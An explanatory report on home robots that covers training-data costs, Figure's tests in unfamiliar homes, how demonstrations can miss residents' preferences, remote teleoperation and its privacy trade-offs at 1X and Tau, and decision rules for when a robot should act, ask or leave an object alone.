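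Demand is still growing. In 张's *机器人开始向更多人类买数据* (2026), Yao Maoqing, who runs a Chinese data supplier, says most robot companies talked about 10,000 hours of data in early 2025 and customers now ask for 10 million. As a supplier, he has an interest in saying so, but he also admits that the market has too much laundry-folding data. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, November 2026) reports that the start-up Memories.ai has launched another platform for paid filming and claims three frontier AI laboratories as customers.

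### What it would cost to teach one home

If a household has 40 chores and the robot needs 50 three-minute demonstrations of each, the demonstrations take 100 hours and cost $3,000 at $30 an hour.

This assumes that every attempt succeeds and that nobody has to reset the room afterwards. DROID's collectors marked roughly 16,000 attempts as failures and 76,000 as successes, a failure rate of about 17%. At that rate, 2,000 good demonstrations take about 2,420 attempts. If the operator also needs two minutes after each attempt to unfold the towels or scatter the toys again, the job takes 202 hours and costs about $6,050.

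A company could instead teach the skills once for all its customers, so that each household only has to teach the robot its own preferences. With five demonstrations per chore and the same allowance for failures and resets, each household's teaching time and cost fall to about 20 hours and $605. If the robot can learn these preferences from a five-minute conversation about each chore, the time and cost fall to 200 minutes and $100.

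But the shared part also costs money. Figure has promised to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in the year after Index's launch, and it aims to build 100,000 robots at its factory over four years. The table shows $1 billion divided among different numbers of homes.

| How the robot learns | Local teaching per home | Local cost | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at home | 202 hours | $6,050 | None |
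| Skills shared by 100,000 homes, five local demonstrations per chore | 20 hours | $605 | $10,000 |
| Skills shared by 1 million homes, five local demonstrations per chore | 20 hours | $605 | $1,000 |
| Skills shared by 1 million homes, a short talk about each chore | 3 hours 20 minutes | $100 | $1,000 |

With five local demonstrations per chore, sharing becomes cheaper at about 184,000 homes. This estimate is rough, because Figure's spending also serves factories and later models, and because 50 demonstrations might not be enough for a robot that starts from nothing. Part of the local cost would also recur whenever a family moved or bought a different dishwasher. Residents could save the wages by teaching the robot themselves, but this would take them 20 hours.

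### Do skills carry over to an unfamiliar home?

Sharing only saves money if a robot can use what it learned elsewhere. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, points out that most commercial robots work in factories and warehouses, where the building and the objects stay the same. Even impressive demos often rely on recordings made in the same room.

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in mock-up homes and in three real ones that were absent from its training data. It could clean a kitchen or bedroom in runs of 10 to 15 minutes. The model splits the problem into two parts:

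π(*a*, *s* | *o*, *l*) = π(*a* | *o*, *s*) · π(*s* | *o*, *l*)

Here *o* is what the robot observes and *l* is the overall instruction, such as "put away the dishes". The model first predicts the next subtask *s* in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements *a* that carry it out. Recordings from other robots help it predict the movements, and pictures and text from the web help it choose the subtask.

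Some preferences also fit into this division. For example, a preference about which cupboard the plates go in changes the subtask but not the grip. Wanting the robot to put the plates down quietly is harder to fit in because it concerns the movements themselves.

Figure ran the largest test so far in unfamiliar homes. Its chief executive announced on 17 September 2026 that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robot to work in them without any new training (Adcock, 2026). Figure had trained the robot's model, Helix 2.5, first on Index and then on recordings of three chores collected in other places. For comparison, it trained a second version on the same recordings without Index. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026) reproduces the counts from the company's report.

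| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure gave no credit for partly finished chores and counted any safety intervention by a person as a failure. This scoring makes the robot look worse at single movements than it is. If the robot had the same independent chance of clearing each toy, a 40% chance of clearing all 14 would mean a 94% chance with each one, though most attempts would still leave something on the floor.

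The time limits were looser, at one minute per toy and three minutes per towel, whereas a person folds a towel in a few seconds. The totals, from an average of 14 trials per home, also don't show how the failures were distributed across homes. A robot that works nearly every time in half of all homes is a very different product from one that works half the time in every home.

These are the company's own numbers, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* cautions that they had no independent peer review. Figure itself warns that general humanoid robotics is still unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

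Still, the comparison between the two versions is good evidence that video of people can teach a robot skills it can use in new rooms. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), reports that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of the previous model, Helix 02, with half as much data about the chores. Helix 02 had achieved that rate at a single site where Figure had also trained it. None of the tested chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, though 1.9% of one day's uploads at the August rate is about 820 hours.

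### Why more demonstrations don't settle what people want

Figure counted a bed as made if the duvet was flat and both pillows and both top corners of the duvet lay in the top third of the bed. It set these rules in advance and ran the test in rented homes with no residents. None of the 94 successful beds would suit someone who likes the duvet folded back to air. The test measured whether a robot could make a bed to Figure's standard in an unfamiliar house, which is a necessary step, but a resident may want it made differently.

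Collecting more recordings doesn't remove this difference. Suppose 70% of people fold towels in thirds and 30% fold them in half, and the operators have the same habits as the residents. With enough data, the trained policy's probabilities approach 70% and 30%. If it chooses at random in those proportions, it suits a randomly chosen resident 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If it always uses the more common fold, it suits 70% of residents. If all 40 chores had a similar split, a robot that always picked the more common way would do 12 of them the wrong way for the average household.

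Robot operators don't have the same habits as residents. Exame's *Figure paga pessoas para dobrar roupa e lavar louça* (2026) reports that Figure employs people in the United States to operate its robots for shifts of up to eight hours, sometimes at night. Someone who folds towels for a whole shift is likely to settle on a quick fold that the grader accepts. Index contributors who film their own chores show how they like things done at home. But households can also hire a contributor through the app, and the video then mixes the worker's habits with what the household asked for.

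A recording also mixes the operator's taste with her skill. She may set a mug down in the middle of the table because she likes it there or because she finds it hard to judge distance through a headset. She may move slowly because she is careful with crockery or because the controls lag. Engineers can correct a habit if they know it isn't a matter of taste. In Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, for example, a robot sorted parcels faster than the people who had demonstrated the job, and its success rate stayed high. Speeding up the robot was safe because everyone wants parcels sorted sooner, but engineers can't assume that everyone wants the mug in the same place.

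Recordings from many demonstrators might help to separate skill from taste. DROID stores an identifier for the person who made each recording, so a developer could compare people. Gripping a plate by the rim is probably skill if nearly everyone does it, while stacking plates by colour may be taste if only one person always does it. The developer could train one part of the policy on what people have in common and another on what distinguishes each person, then fit only the second part to a new household. This method would sometimes mistake circumstances for taste, since a person may stack plates oddly because of a sore shoulder or a low shelf.

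The captions rarely show whether anyone wanted what the robot did. For DROID, paid workers watched each recording afterwards and wrote up to three instructions that would fit it. "Put the cup on the shelf" describes what the robot did, but the worker who wrote it could not know whether anyone in the building wanted it there.

Demonstrations rarely show what a robot must not do. No operator puts a grandfather's pill box in a drawer, but few recordings contain a pill box at all. The training formula makes unrecorded actions less likely only in situations that resemble the recorded ones. If the robot has seen hundreds of coffee tables cleared and none with medicine on them, clearing the medicine away is a natural extension of what it learned. DROID's failed attempts don't help much, because they show operators failing at a task rather than completing one they shouldn't have done.

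A company could stage rooms with pill boxes, unopened letters and half-built castles, and record people working around them. This would probably teach a robot a useful general caution, but it would cost more per hour than ordinary filming.

### Good demonstrations and untrained teachers

Demonstrations can also be bad in ways unrelated to preferences. Suppose half the operators carry a cup round the left of a vase and half round the right. A simple network trained to minimise its average error will steer between the two routes and hit the vase. Recent policies avoid this by learning a distribution of movements and picking one. Khazatsky and colleagues used diffusion, in which the network starts from random movements and removes the noise step by step until it arrives at one of the recorded routes. Black and colleagues used a related method called flow matching.

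Perfect demonstrations also fall short, because they don't show a robot how to recover from mistakes. At 15 commands a second, a three-minute chore takes 2,700 commands, and small errors can put the robot in positions the demonstrations never covered. Recordings in which someone drops a sock and picks it up again help fill that gap. *MolmoAct2* used a version of DROID from which failed attempts and long pauses had been removed, leaving 74,604 recordings. Removing them makes sense for teaching movement, but an operator sometimes pauses because she isn't sure whether she should touch something, and deleting the pause removes a rare sign of her doubt.

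Most residents have never operated a robot, so their demonstrations are likely to be worse than those of DROID's collectors. Tech Briefs reports that Nakul Gopalan at Arizona State University invited ordinary people to use a joystick to teach a robot arm to make sandwiches, which involved cutting cheese, slicing bread and spreading butter. Spreading butter was difficult because people rely on touch to do it, and the robot had only vision. The robot learned some recipes from as few as five demonstrations by a non-expert, though the article gives no success rate. The cost estimate uses this best-case figure of five.

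Gopalan wants robots to adapt when, for example, somebody's grandmother decides she doesn't want mayonnaise. The grandmother could say so in a sentence, and making five sandwiches without mayonnaise to teach the robot this would waste her time. Demonstration works better for what people find hard to describe, such as how thickly to spread the butter. Even then, the robot may copy something the person doesn't want, since people in Hertel and colleagues' experiments wanted much smoother movements than they had shown.

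π0.5 learned partly from a cheaper kind of lesson. People watched the robot and talked it through a chore one step at a time, telling it which subtask to do next. The robot already knew how to make the movements, so nobody needed a joystick. A resident could teach a robot her order for unloading the dishwasher this way in about the time it takes to unload it. For this to work, the robot has to be able to do each step when told to, and the 40% result with toys suggests that many can't yet do so reliably.

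### Video, world models and practice

One alternative to expensive demonstrations is video that people were going to make anyway. Figure's *Project Go-Big* trained a robot to walk through cluttered homes on commands such as "Walk to the kitchen table" using only first-person video of people, with no robot demonstrations. Sacra reports that a partnership with the property company Brookfield gives Figure access to video from 100,000 homes. Walking suits this approach because the robot only has to know where to go. Folding a towel depends on grip and pressure, which video doesn't record, and Helix 2.5 still needed additional recordings of its three chores. Filming inside so many homes also raises privacy questions.

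A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, often as video. 1X, which makes the home robot NEO, announced in January 2026 that it had started using one to control the robot's movements (1X, 2026). Given a request and a view of the room, the model generates a video of the robot doing the task. A second network, called an inverse dynamics model, then infers the movements needed to match the video. According to 1X, NEO could open a sliding door and iron a shirt without any examples of those tasks in its data.

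The announcement is a press release and gives no success rates. 1X's own sales plans suggest more modest abilities. Market Business News reports that NEO will arrive with "basic autonomy" and that owners can book a remote expert for harder jobs. A model trained on internet video has the same weakness on preferences as one trained on paid operators. If a resident asks for a tidy living room, it will tend to generate the sort of tidy living room that people film. But the resident could look at the generated result before the robot touched anything, which isn't possible with a policy that outputs only movements.

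A robot can also practise by itself, and in simulation this is already routine for movement. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for balance and whole-body motion that trained in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. The start-up Antioch raised $32 million shortly after Index's launch by arguing that accurate simulation is cheaper than recording the real world, and that most robot companies can't afford an operation like Figure's. A simulator can easily detect whether a robot has fallen over, but to check whether a room is tidy, it needs someone to define "tidy", which brings back the problem of reward functions that leave out the vase.

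Practice in real rooms avoids simulator errors, but it is slow and things get broken. It can also lack variety. In Khazatsky and colleagues' comparison of older collections, one project had gathered 800,000 recordings from scripted movements and the robots' own attempts, over ten times as many as DROID, but all of them came from a single scene and covered two kinds of action. Robots can easily repeat an attempt if they stay in one place, but homes differ too much for recordings from one place to be enough.

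1X expects NEO to gather its own data in customers' homes, which would solve the problem of variety. The robot would then need a way to score each attempt. A camera can check that a towel's corners meet within an inch, the standard Figure used, so a robot could practise that fold until it rarely failed. A resident who folds her towels in half would still have to tell the robot to fold them that way.

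## What changes when a remote worker operates the robot in someone's home?

A robot that hasn't learned to fold towels in half can still do so if a person steers it. Companies use teleoperation to record demonstrations and also offer it as a service for chores the robot can't do alone. The operator knows what a brick castle is and why nobody should throw out an unopened letter. But she is also a stranger looking around the house through a camera, and she works for the company that supplied the robot.

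1X plans to sell or rent people a robot and supply an operator when they book one. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, keeps its robots and sends them to clean homes, with a person steering each one remotely.

### Booking an operator for NEO

The owner of a NEO, 1X's home robot, gives it a list of chores and a time to do them. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), says the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through any chore it doesn't know, and the robot is supposed to learn from this. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* describes the expert as a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset who takes control of the robot and may see the home through its cameras. According to Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries*, the operator can see whatever the robot does in the house, and 1X records the process for later training.

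An owner doesn't have to book an expert. If she does, 1X lets her set up no-go zones and have faces blurred in the video. She can also opt out of helping to improve NEO, and TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's assurance that it doesn't sell the data or use it to build a profile of her. The launch announcement gives no limit on how long 1X keeps recordings. If faces are blurred, the operator can't see that the grandfather is annoyed about his pill box.

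NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month on subscription. Jang and colleagues promised that from the first day it would open doors, fetch things and turn off lights. But SlashGear reports that an operator controlled every task when The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025. The New York Times' *How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality* describes a demonstration in which the robot walked through a dining room and kitchen by itself, but a technician guided its hands and spoke for it. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, has said that NEO will do most tasks autonomously in 2026, though not very well at first.

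1X (2026) announced in April that its factory had begun full-scale production. The first robots were going to its own laboratory and home tests, and it planned to ship to customers later in the year. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of 2026, with operators steering it at first. Neither report confirms a delivery to a customer, so the evidence about NEO's operator service is limited to 1X's promises and a few demonstrations.

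### A cleaning visit from Tau

Tau has been cleaning homes since late July 2026. Customers join a waitlist, and Tau invites some of them. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that customers can book one, two or three hours at a time, as often as every week, and that Tau now serves Los Angeles as well as the San Francisco Bay Area. Tau usually sends two robots.

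The robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in when booking, and she can put any other room, area or object off limits. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* adds that an adult must stay home for the whole visit, and that the robots won't do anything involving medication or cash. The robots should therefore leave the grandfather's pill box on the coffee table. Anyone present can stop the visit, though the customer may then lose her money, according to The Gadgeteer (2026).

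KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026) reports that the operator sees live video from cameras on the robot's head and both wrists. She can speak through the robot, but she can't hear anyone because Tau has disabled the robot's microphones. This keeps the family's conversations private, but a resident who remembers halfway through the cleaning that the old newspaper contains an obituary has to wave or hold a note up to the camera to tell the operator.

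Tau's founders seem to disagree about how much the robots can do alone. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) reports co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl's claim that the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help. Yet chief executive Alex Koch told CBS News in August that the robots don't know where to vacuum without direction, which mostly comes from people, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How Much Does Tau Robotics' Home Cleaning Robot Cost?* The robots may have improved since then, but the two statements could also both be true. Software can push a vacuum cleaner across a floor while a person decides which parts to clean, and it is this decision that depends on what the household wants. For harder jobs, such as making beds and folding laundry, the operator performs the motions and the robot copies them.

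Tau records video of every visit, and customers can't opt out. Its website describes the video as "the training data" rather than a byproduct of the cleaning. The footage includes unblurred faces, though Tau promises not to run facial recognition on it. Supervisors and support staff can watch it after a complaint or a safety problem, and Tau's engineers and outside data contractors also have access. Tau keeps the video indefinitely unless the customer asks the company to delete it. If the video has already been used in training, Tau won't use it again but can't remove what the model learned from it. Tau also keeps a service record of each job for seven years.

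The off-limits list is an instruction to the operator, so it protects a room only as long as she follows it. It protects objects less, because even if she leaves a lodger's letter untouched on the coffee table, the camera will still film the address on the envelope.

Reports differ on whether Tau charges customers, but the evidence that it does is better. In September, Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) gave a price of $30 for an hour with one robot and $60 with two. Tau also charged $30 to an MIT Technology Review reporter who booked without at first mentioning being a reporter. By November, according to Newsroom America, it was charging $60 for a weekly cleaning with two robots and $100 for a single visit. Maxam still gives $30 an hour in December, which is the same rate per robot if a $60 visit lasts an hour. TecnoAndroid reports that customers pay nothing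 because Tau wants the footage, but cites only "available information".

The reporter got one visit free because it went badly. The robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. A second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The operator presumably knew that taps should be off, but she could see and act in the house only through three cameras and a pair of 3D-printed claws.

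### Do people feel in control?

A resident can decide what either company's robot does, up to a point, and still feel that somebody else is running it. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, surveyed 21 people at the University of Washington about this feeling. A sense of agency is a person's feeling of control over their actions and the consequences. Participants watched a video of a household robot and read descriptions of four versions of it. For each version, they answered six questions, for example about how much control they would have and how predictable the results would be. The researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and fitted this model:

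rating = 3.365 − 0.865*A* − 1.996*T* + 0.980*AT*

*A* is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and 0 if a person steers it. *T* is 1 if a third party (the manufacturer or a hired operator) programs or steers it, and 0 if the user does. The table leaves out the 1.250 that the full model adds for users who trust the third party.

| Robot | *A* | *T* | Predicted rating | Loss of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
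| The user steers it | 0 | 0 | 3.37 | None |
| The user teaches it and it then acts alone | 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| The manufacturer programs it and it acts alone | 1 | 1 | 1.48 | 1.88 |
| A remote professional steers it | 0 | 1 | 1.37 | 2.00 |

The model predicts almost the same loss of control whether the manufacturer's software or a remote professional operates the robot, and participants' ratings of how much control they expected to feel did not differ significantly between the two. Letting users teach the robot increased expected control much more than having a professional steer it, even though the robot they had taught then acted by itself.

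Part of the similarity may come from the rating scale. Without the interaction term, 0.980*AT*, the two losses would add up to 2.86 and the manufacturer's robot would score 0.50, below the scale's minimum of 1. Participants who already felt they had almost no control over a robot could not rate their control much lower.

Trust in the operator makes a large difference. For someone who trusts the operator, the predicted rating of the teleoperated robot rises to 2.62, slightly above the 2.50 for a robot the user has taught. Yang and colleagues doubt that people would trust an operator that fully with every chore.

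Participants also ranked the four robots for six tasks, and these rankings separate the operator from the autonomous robot more clearly.

- For watering plants and fetching the post, most preferred a robot that acts alone, whether the manufacturer or the user had programmed it. Over a third raised concerns about security or trust, such as a stranger seeing their packages and address.
- For feeding a dog and playing board games with an ill mother, most wanted to steer the robot themselves. Opinion split on the next best choice, with 43% preferring a robot they had taught to a remote operator. One participant compared the operator to a pet sitter.
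- For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medicine after surgery, participants overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves, and they ranked the manufacturer's autonomous robot last.

People may feel equally powerless whether a remote operator or the manufacturer's software controls the robot, and still prefer the operator when a mistake could hurt someone.

The sample can't support much more than that. Eighteen of the 21 participants were women, all were between 18 and 34, and the researchers recruited them at a university. Few had used a robot before, and they judged robots they had only read about. Only about four people (20%) mentioned distrusting third parties in the caregiving tasks, and all of them preferred a robot they had taught.

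The descriptions also differed in ways whose effects the model doesn't separate. The remote professional could log in whenever the robot was on, the manufacturer's robot could start chores without a command, and users could take over the robot they had taught. NEO owners, by contrast, schedule each session. Participants might have rated a remote operator higher if she could log in only at scheduled times.

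### People who rely on a robot's help

Someone who can't lift a fork has more to gain from a robot, and more to lose if it ignores their wishes, than a healthy student who can water her own plants if she dislikes remote operators. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee and others, 2020) reports that people with mobility impairments, when asked about robots that feed them, showed no preference for a partly autonomous robot over one with little autonomy. Yang and colleagues cite similar research on feeding and on a navigation assistant for blind travellers, in which users wanted to take control at various points and did not want a fully autonomous robot. They also cite an experiment in which giving an object-grasping robot more autonomy improved its performance but reduced users' sense of agency.

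These studies suggest that disabled people don't simply want the robot to do as much as possible, so the preference for control in the Washington survey isn't limited to young volunteers. But Yang and colleagues note that earlier studies of agency and autonomy had not included robots with a third-party operator. Someone who wants to choose each bite of a meal may not want a stranger making that choice.

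Survey participants most liked controlling the robot themselves for risky tasks, but that option may not be open to people who would find steering it slow or exhausting. A remote operator could fetch them a drink today, but might also see them undressed or on a bad day, far more often than an operator who vacuums once a week would see anyone. Yang and colleagues call for research with physically disabled people on these choices. A useful trial would let the same people try an operator, an autonomous robot and a robot they control, in their own homes, for long enough that the novelty wears off.

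### Is it like letting in a cleaner?

People already let strangers into their homes to clean, and a remote operator can provide similar help without waiting for autonomous robots to improve. In Figure's tests in unfamiliar homes, an autonomous robot cleared up all the toys in only 40% of attempts, so a parent who needs the floor clear this evening may reasonably prefer a robot operated by a person.

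An operator can also handle situations no engineer planned for. If she finds an earring in the dust under the sofa, she knows it isn't rubbish, even if no training recording included one. If a toddler wanders in, she can stop. A machine could do both if its training had covered these cases, but a person can do them without that training.

In some ways, the operator intrudes less than a cleaner would. Tau's operators can't hear the family talk and can't pocket anything. The work may suit the operator too. One Tau customer, who also employs a human cleaner, pointed out in a video that the operator gets paid without having to travel, park or carry equipment. Weinzierl argues that cleaning has high turnover and a risk of injury, and that few people want to do it. Koch told ABC7 News that many early customers had rarely or never hired a cleaner. If so, the robots aren't simply taking cleaners'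 jobs, but Koch has an interest in saying this, and Tau has few customers so far.

The recording is the clearest difference between a remote operator and a cleaner. A cleaner remembers some of what she sees, and nobody can delete those memories either, but other people can't watch them. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that workers who labelled training images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner had posted some in closed social media groups, including images of a woman on the toilet. iRobot said that the people in the test homes had agreed to share their data. These robots had no remote operators, so vetting the person who steers a robot doesn't rule out the same kind of leak. Tau's outside contractors could leak footage in a similar way. Its footage also shows guests, who never saw the booking form.

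A resident can also meet a cleaner, watch her work and recognise her the following week. IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics* points out that people may not know whether a remote operator or software is controlling a robot. If the newspaper with the obituary goes missing, the resident could ask a cleaner what she did with it, but with a robot the resident would first need to know who or what was controlling it at the time. If a different operator takes over the next week, they will know to keep such papers only if somebody wrote it down.

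People seem to treat robotic and human help differently even before anything goes wrong. Participants in the Washington survey wanted to be more involved in a task when a robot was helping than when a person was. That question compared only human and robotic help, so it doesn't show how involved people would want to be with a remotely operated robot, which combines the two.

A humanoid robot also brings hazards that a human cleaner doesn't. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that these machines are heavy and can fall over, and that they can hit people nearby as they thrash about trying to get up. Their grippers can also pinch. He wouldn't want one near a small child, even with a sensible person at the controls.

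Both companies intend to use operators only temporarily. Operators are expensive, and The Gadgeteer wonders whether Tau can keep its $30 price if every visit includes an hour of an operator's time. Koch wants to do 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. With two robots per visit, each operated for an hour, that would take 50 full-time operators. 1X says it sold more than 10,000 robots in five days, and if every buyer booked an expert for one hour a week, the company would need 250 full-time operators.

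Koch expects the technicians to be phased out around 2028 or 2029. Until then, Tau's operators decide during each visit when to let the robot work alone and when to take over, so the change can happen gradually. A household that let a stranger see into its home because it wanted a person's judgement could get less of that judgement each month, while the cameras record as much as before.

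## What should the machine do when it is unsure?

A robot working without a remote operator will often be unable to tell whether an old newspaper matters. It can throw the paper out, leave it, or ask.

### Act, ask or leave it alone

Suppose the robot thinks there is a probability *p* that the residents want an old newspaper thrown out. Throwing out a paper nobody wants is worth 1, throwing out one that somebody was keeping costs 20, and leaving the paper alone is worth 0. Interrupting someone with a question costs 0.2. If the answer is always right, the expected values are:

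- throw it out: *p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 21*p* − 20
- ask first: *p* − 0.2
- leave it: 0

Asking avoids the loss of 20, because the robot throws the paper out only if someone says yes. Asking is better than leaving the paper when *p* is above 0.2, and throwing the paper out without asking is best when *p* is above 0.99.

In the earlier example of the two flats, where one household in twenty kept such papers, *p* was 0.95. Throwing the paper out is then worth −0.05 and asking is worth 0.75.

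In general, if a correct action is worth *b*, a mistake costs *L* and a question costs *c*, the robot should ask when

*c*/*b* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

| Situation | Cost of a question | Cost of a mistake | Leave it | Ask | Throw it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary afternoon | 0.2 | 20 | Below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| Guests at dinner | 0.6 | 20 | Below 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.97 | Above 0.97 |
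| Papers go in a box by the door, where anyone can fetch them back | 0.2 | 0.5 | Below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.60 | Above 0.60 |
| Guests at dinner, and papers go in the box | 0.6 | 0.5 | Below 0.33 | Never | Above 0.33 |

A question is more useful if the robot can reuse the answer. If ten similar papers will turn up and one answer covers them all, the robot should ask whenever *p* is between 0.02 and 0.999. But a resident who says old papers can go may be thinking of last week's and have forgotten the one with the obituary.

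Software was already making this kind of choice in 1999, when *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz) described LookOut, an email and calendar assistant at Microsoft Research. LookOut had learned from about 1,000 example messages to estimate how likely the user was to want an appointment after opening an email. Depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of each option, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. If the user ignored its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

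Horvitz also recommended doing less, but doing it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. A robot that is unsure what to do with a newspaper could likewise move it to a side table. If moving it there is worth 0.5 whatever the residents want, the robot should ask only when *p* is between 0.7 and 0.99, and use the side table when *p* is below 0.7.

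Someone has to assign values to the annoyance of a question and the harm of a mistake, and both vary. The tenth question of an afternoon is more annoying than the first, and people who face too many may stop thinking about their answers, as computer users do with approval prompts. The harm of a mistake depends on the household. A robot that can't tell whether a paper matters also can't tell whether to rate the harm of losing it at 20 or 0.5, so a designer would have to set high default values for things like papers, medicine and anything handmade. The calculation also assumes that people can answer correctly, which they can't always do about preferences they haven't formed.

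### How sure is sure enough?

The robot's probabilities also have to be accurate. Suppose it is 99.5% sure that each of many newspapers can be thrown out, but is right about only 90% of them. It will throw them all out without asking, and the average value of doing so will be −1.1 per newspaper.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built KnowNo, a system to deal with overconfident language models. The model reads an instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, for an option not listed. The model then answers the resulting multiple-choice question, which gives a probability for each letter.

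To decide which options the robot can safely ignore, engineers collect *N* example scenarios and label the right option in each. For every example, they calculate 1 − *f*, where *f* is the probability the model gave to the right option. They sort these values from smallest to largest and take the value *q* in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the failure rate they are willing to accept. In each new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If only one option is left, it acts on that option. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

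With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, *q* is the 341st smallest value. If that value is 0.93, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.07. When told to put a newspaper away, it might give 0.80 to the recycling bin, 0.12 to the side table and very little to anything else. It would then ask which of the two to use. If it gave 0.95 to the bin and 0.03 to the table, it would use the bin without asking.

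This method is a form of conformal prediction. As long as new scenarios come from the same source as the examples, the robot will keep the right option at least 1 − ε of the time, however unreliable the model's own probabilities are. (In practice, Ren and colleagues made the cut-off slightly stricter, to be 99% sure that their particular set of examples was good enough.) With a worse model, the robot asks for help more often. In kitchen tasks, KnowNo asked 67% of the time with one language model and 86% of the time with an older one that was biased towards the letters D and E.

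Ren and colleagues also had a real robot arm sort toy food for a simulated person who liked healthy food. The task took several steps, so they set the cut-off using the model's lowest confidence at any step. They aimed for a 75% success rate and got 74%, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked. KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method needed help at 72% of steps to succeed about as often. The tasks were ambiguous by design, so everyday chores would probably need fewer questions.

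The guarantee treats all failures alike, so a robot that fails 15% of the time might be misplacing napkins or throwing out obituaries. A designer could set ε separately for different objects, such as 0.15 for napkins and 0.01 for papers and medicine, but each group would need its own examples. Labelling 400 examples took between an hour and a half and four hours.

The examples also have to resemble the home where the robot works. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting these examples from its user, who might have to answer hundreds of questions before the robot could decide when to ask for help. The guarantee covers only the robot's choice of step, and assumes that the robot recognises the objects and can carry out the step. In the kitchen tests, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

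*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes later ways of detecting ambiguity. Introspective Planning (2024) extends KnowNo by having the language model also explain why each option is safe and valid, using examples of earlier decisions. CLARA (2024) changes the order of the objects in the scene description and treats the request as ambiguous if the model's answer changes. Chisari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision-language model to find ambiguity in the camera image itself.

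Recognising uncertainty doesn't reveal what the person wants, though. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, tested Introspective Planning on kitchen choices that depended on personal taste. It got 51% of them right, while a language model with no information about the user got 50%.

### Choosing the question

A robot that has decided to ask still has to choose a question. One common rule for preference queries is to pick the one with the largest expected information gain:

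H(*a*) − E[H(*a* | *w*)]

Here *a* is the person's answer, *w* is a candidate for what they want, and H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the robot can't predict the answer. The second term, which is subtracted, is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew what the person wanted. If the robot asked which of two identical mugs should go on the left, it couldn't predict the answer but would learn nothing from it.

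A resident's choice between two options gives a robot at most one bit of information, which is enough to halve the possibilities. Suppose the robot has eight equally likely theories about how she wants her shelves arranged. If four theories predict that she will choose one option and four predict the other, her answer yields one bit, so three such comparisons identify the right theory. A comparison that splits the theories seven against one yields only 0.54 bits on average. If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, even the best comparison yields only 0.53 bits, so the robot needs about six comparisons.

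But each answer is usually accurate about the point it addresses, because a person choosing between two robot movements only has to recognise the one she prefers, not perform it. In Hertel and colleagues' experiments, asking people to compare a smooth movement with a jerky one would have directly revealed the preference for smoothness that the demonstrations obscured.

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) introduces DemPref, a method that uses a few demonstrations to rule out most possible reward functions, then uses comparisons to choose among the rest. The robot updates its beliefs after each demonstration and each answer, as in inverse reinforcement learning, and the demonstrations also help it choose better pairs for people to compare. In numerical experiments, DemPref was significantly more efficient than a standard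 method that used only comparisons. In a user study, people rated the robot better at learning what they wanted than one trained by inverse reinforcement learning, and they preferred to train it this way.

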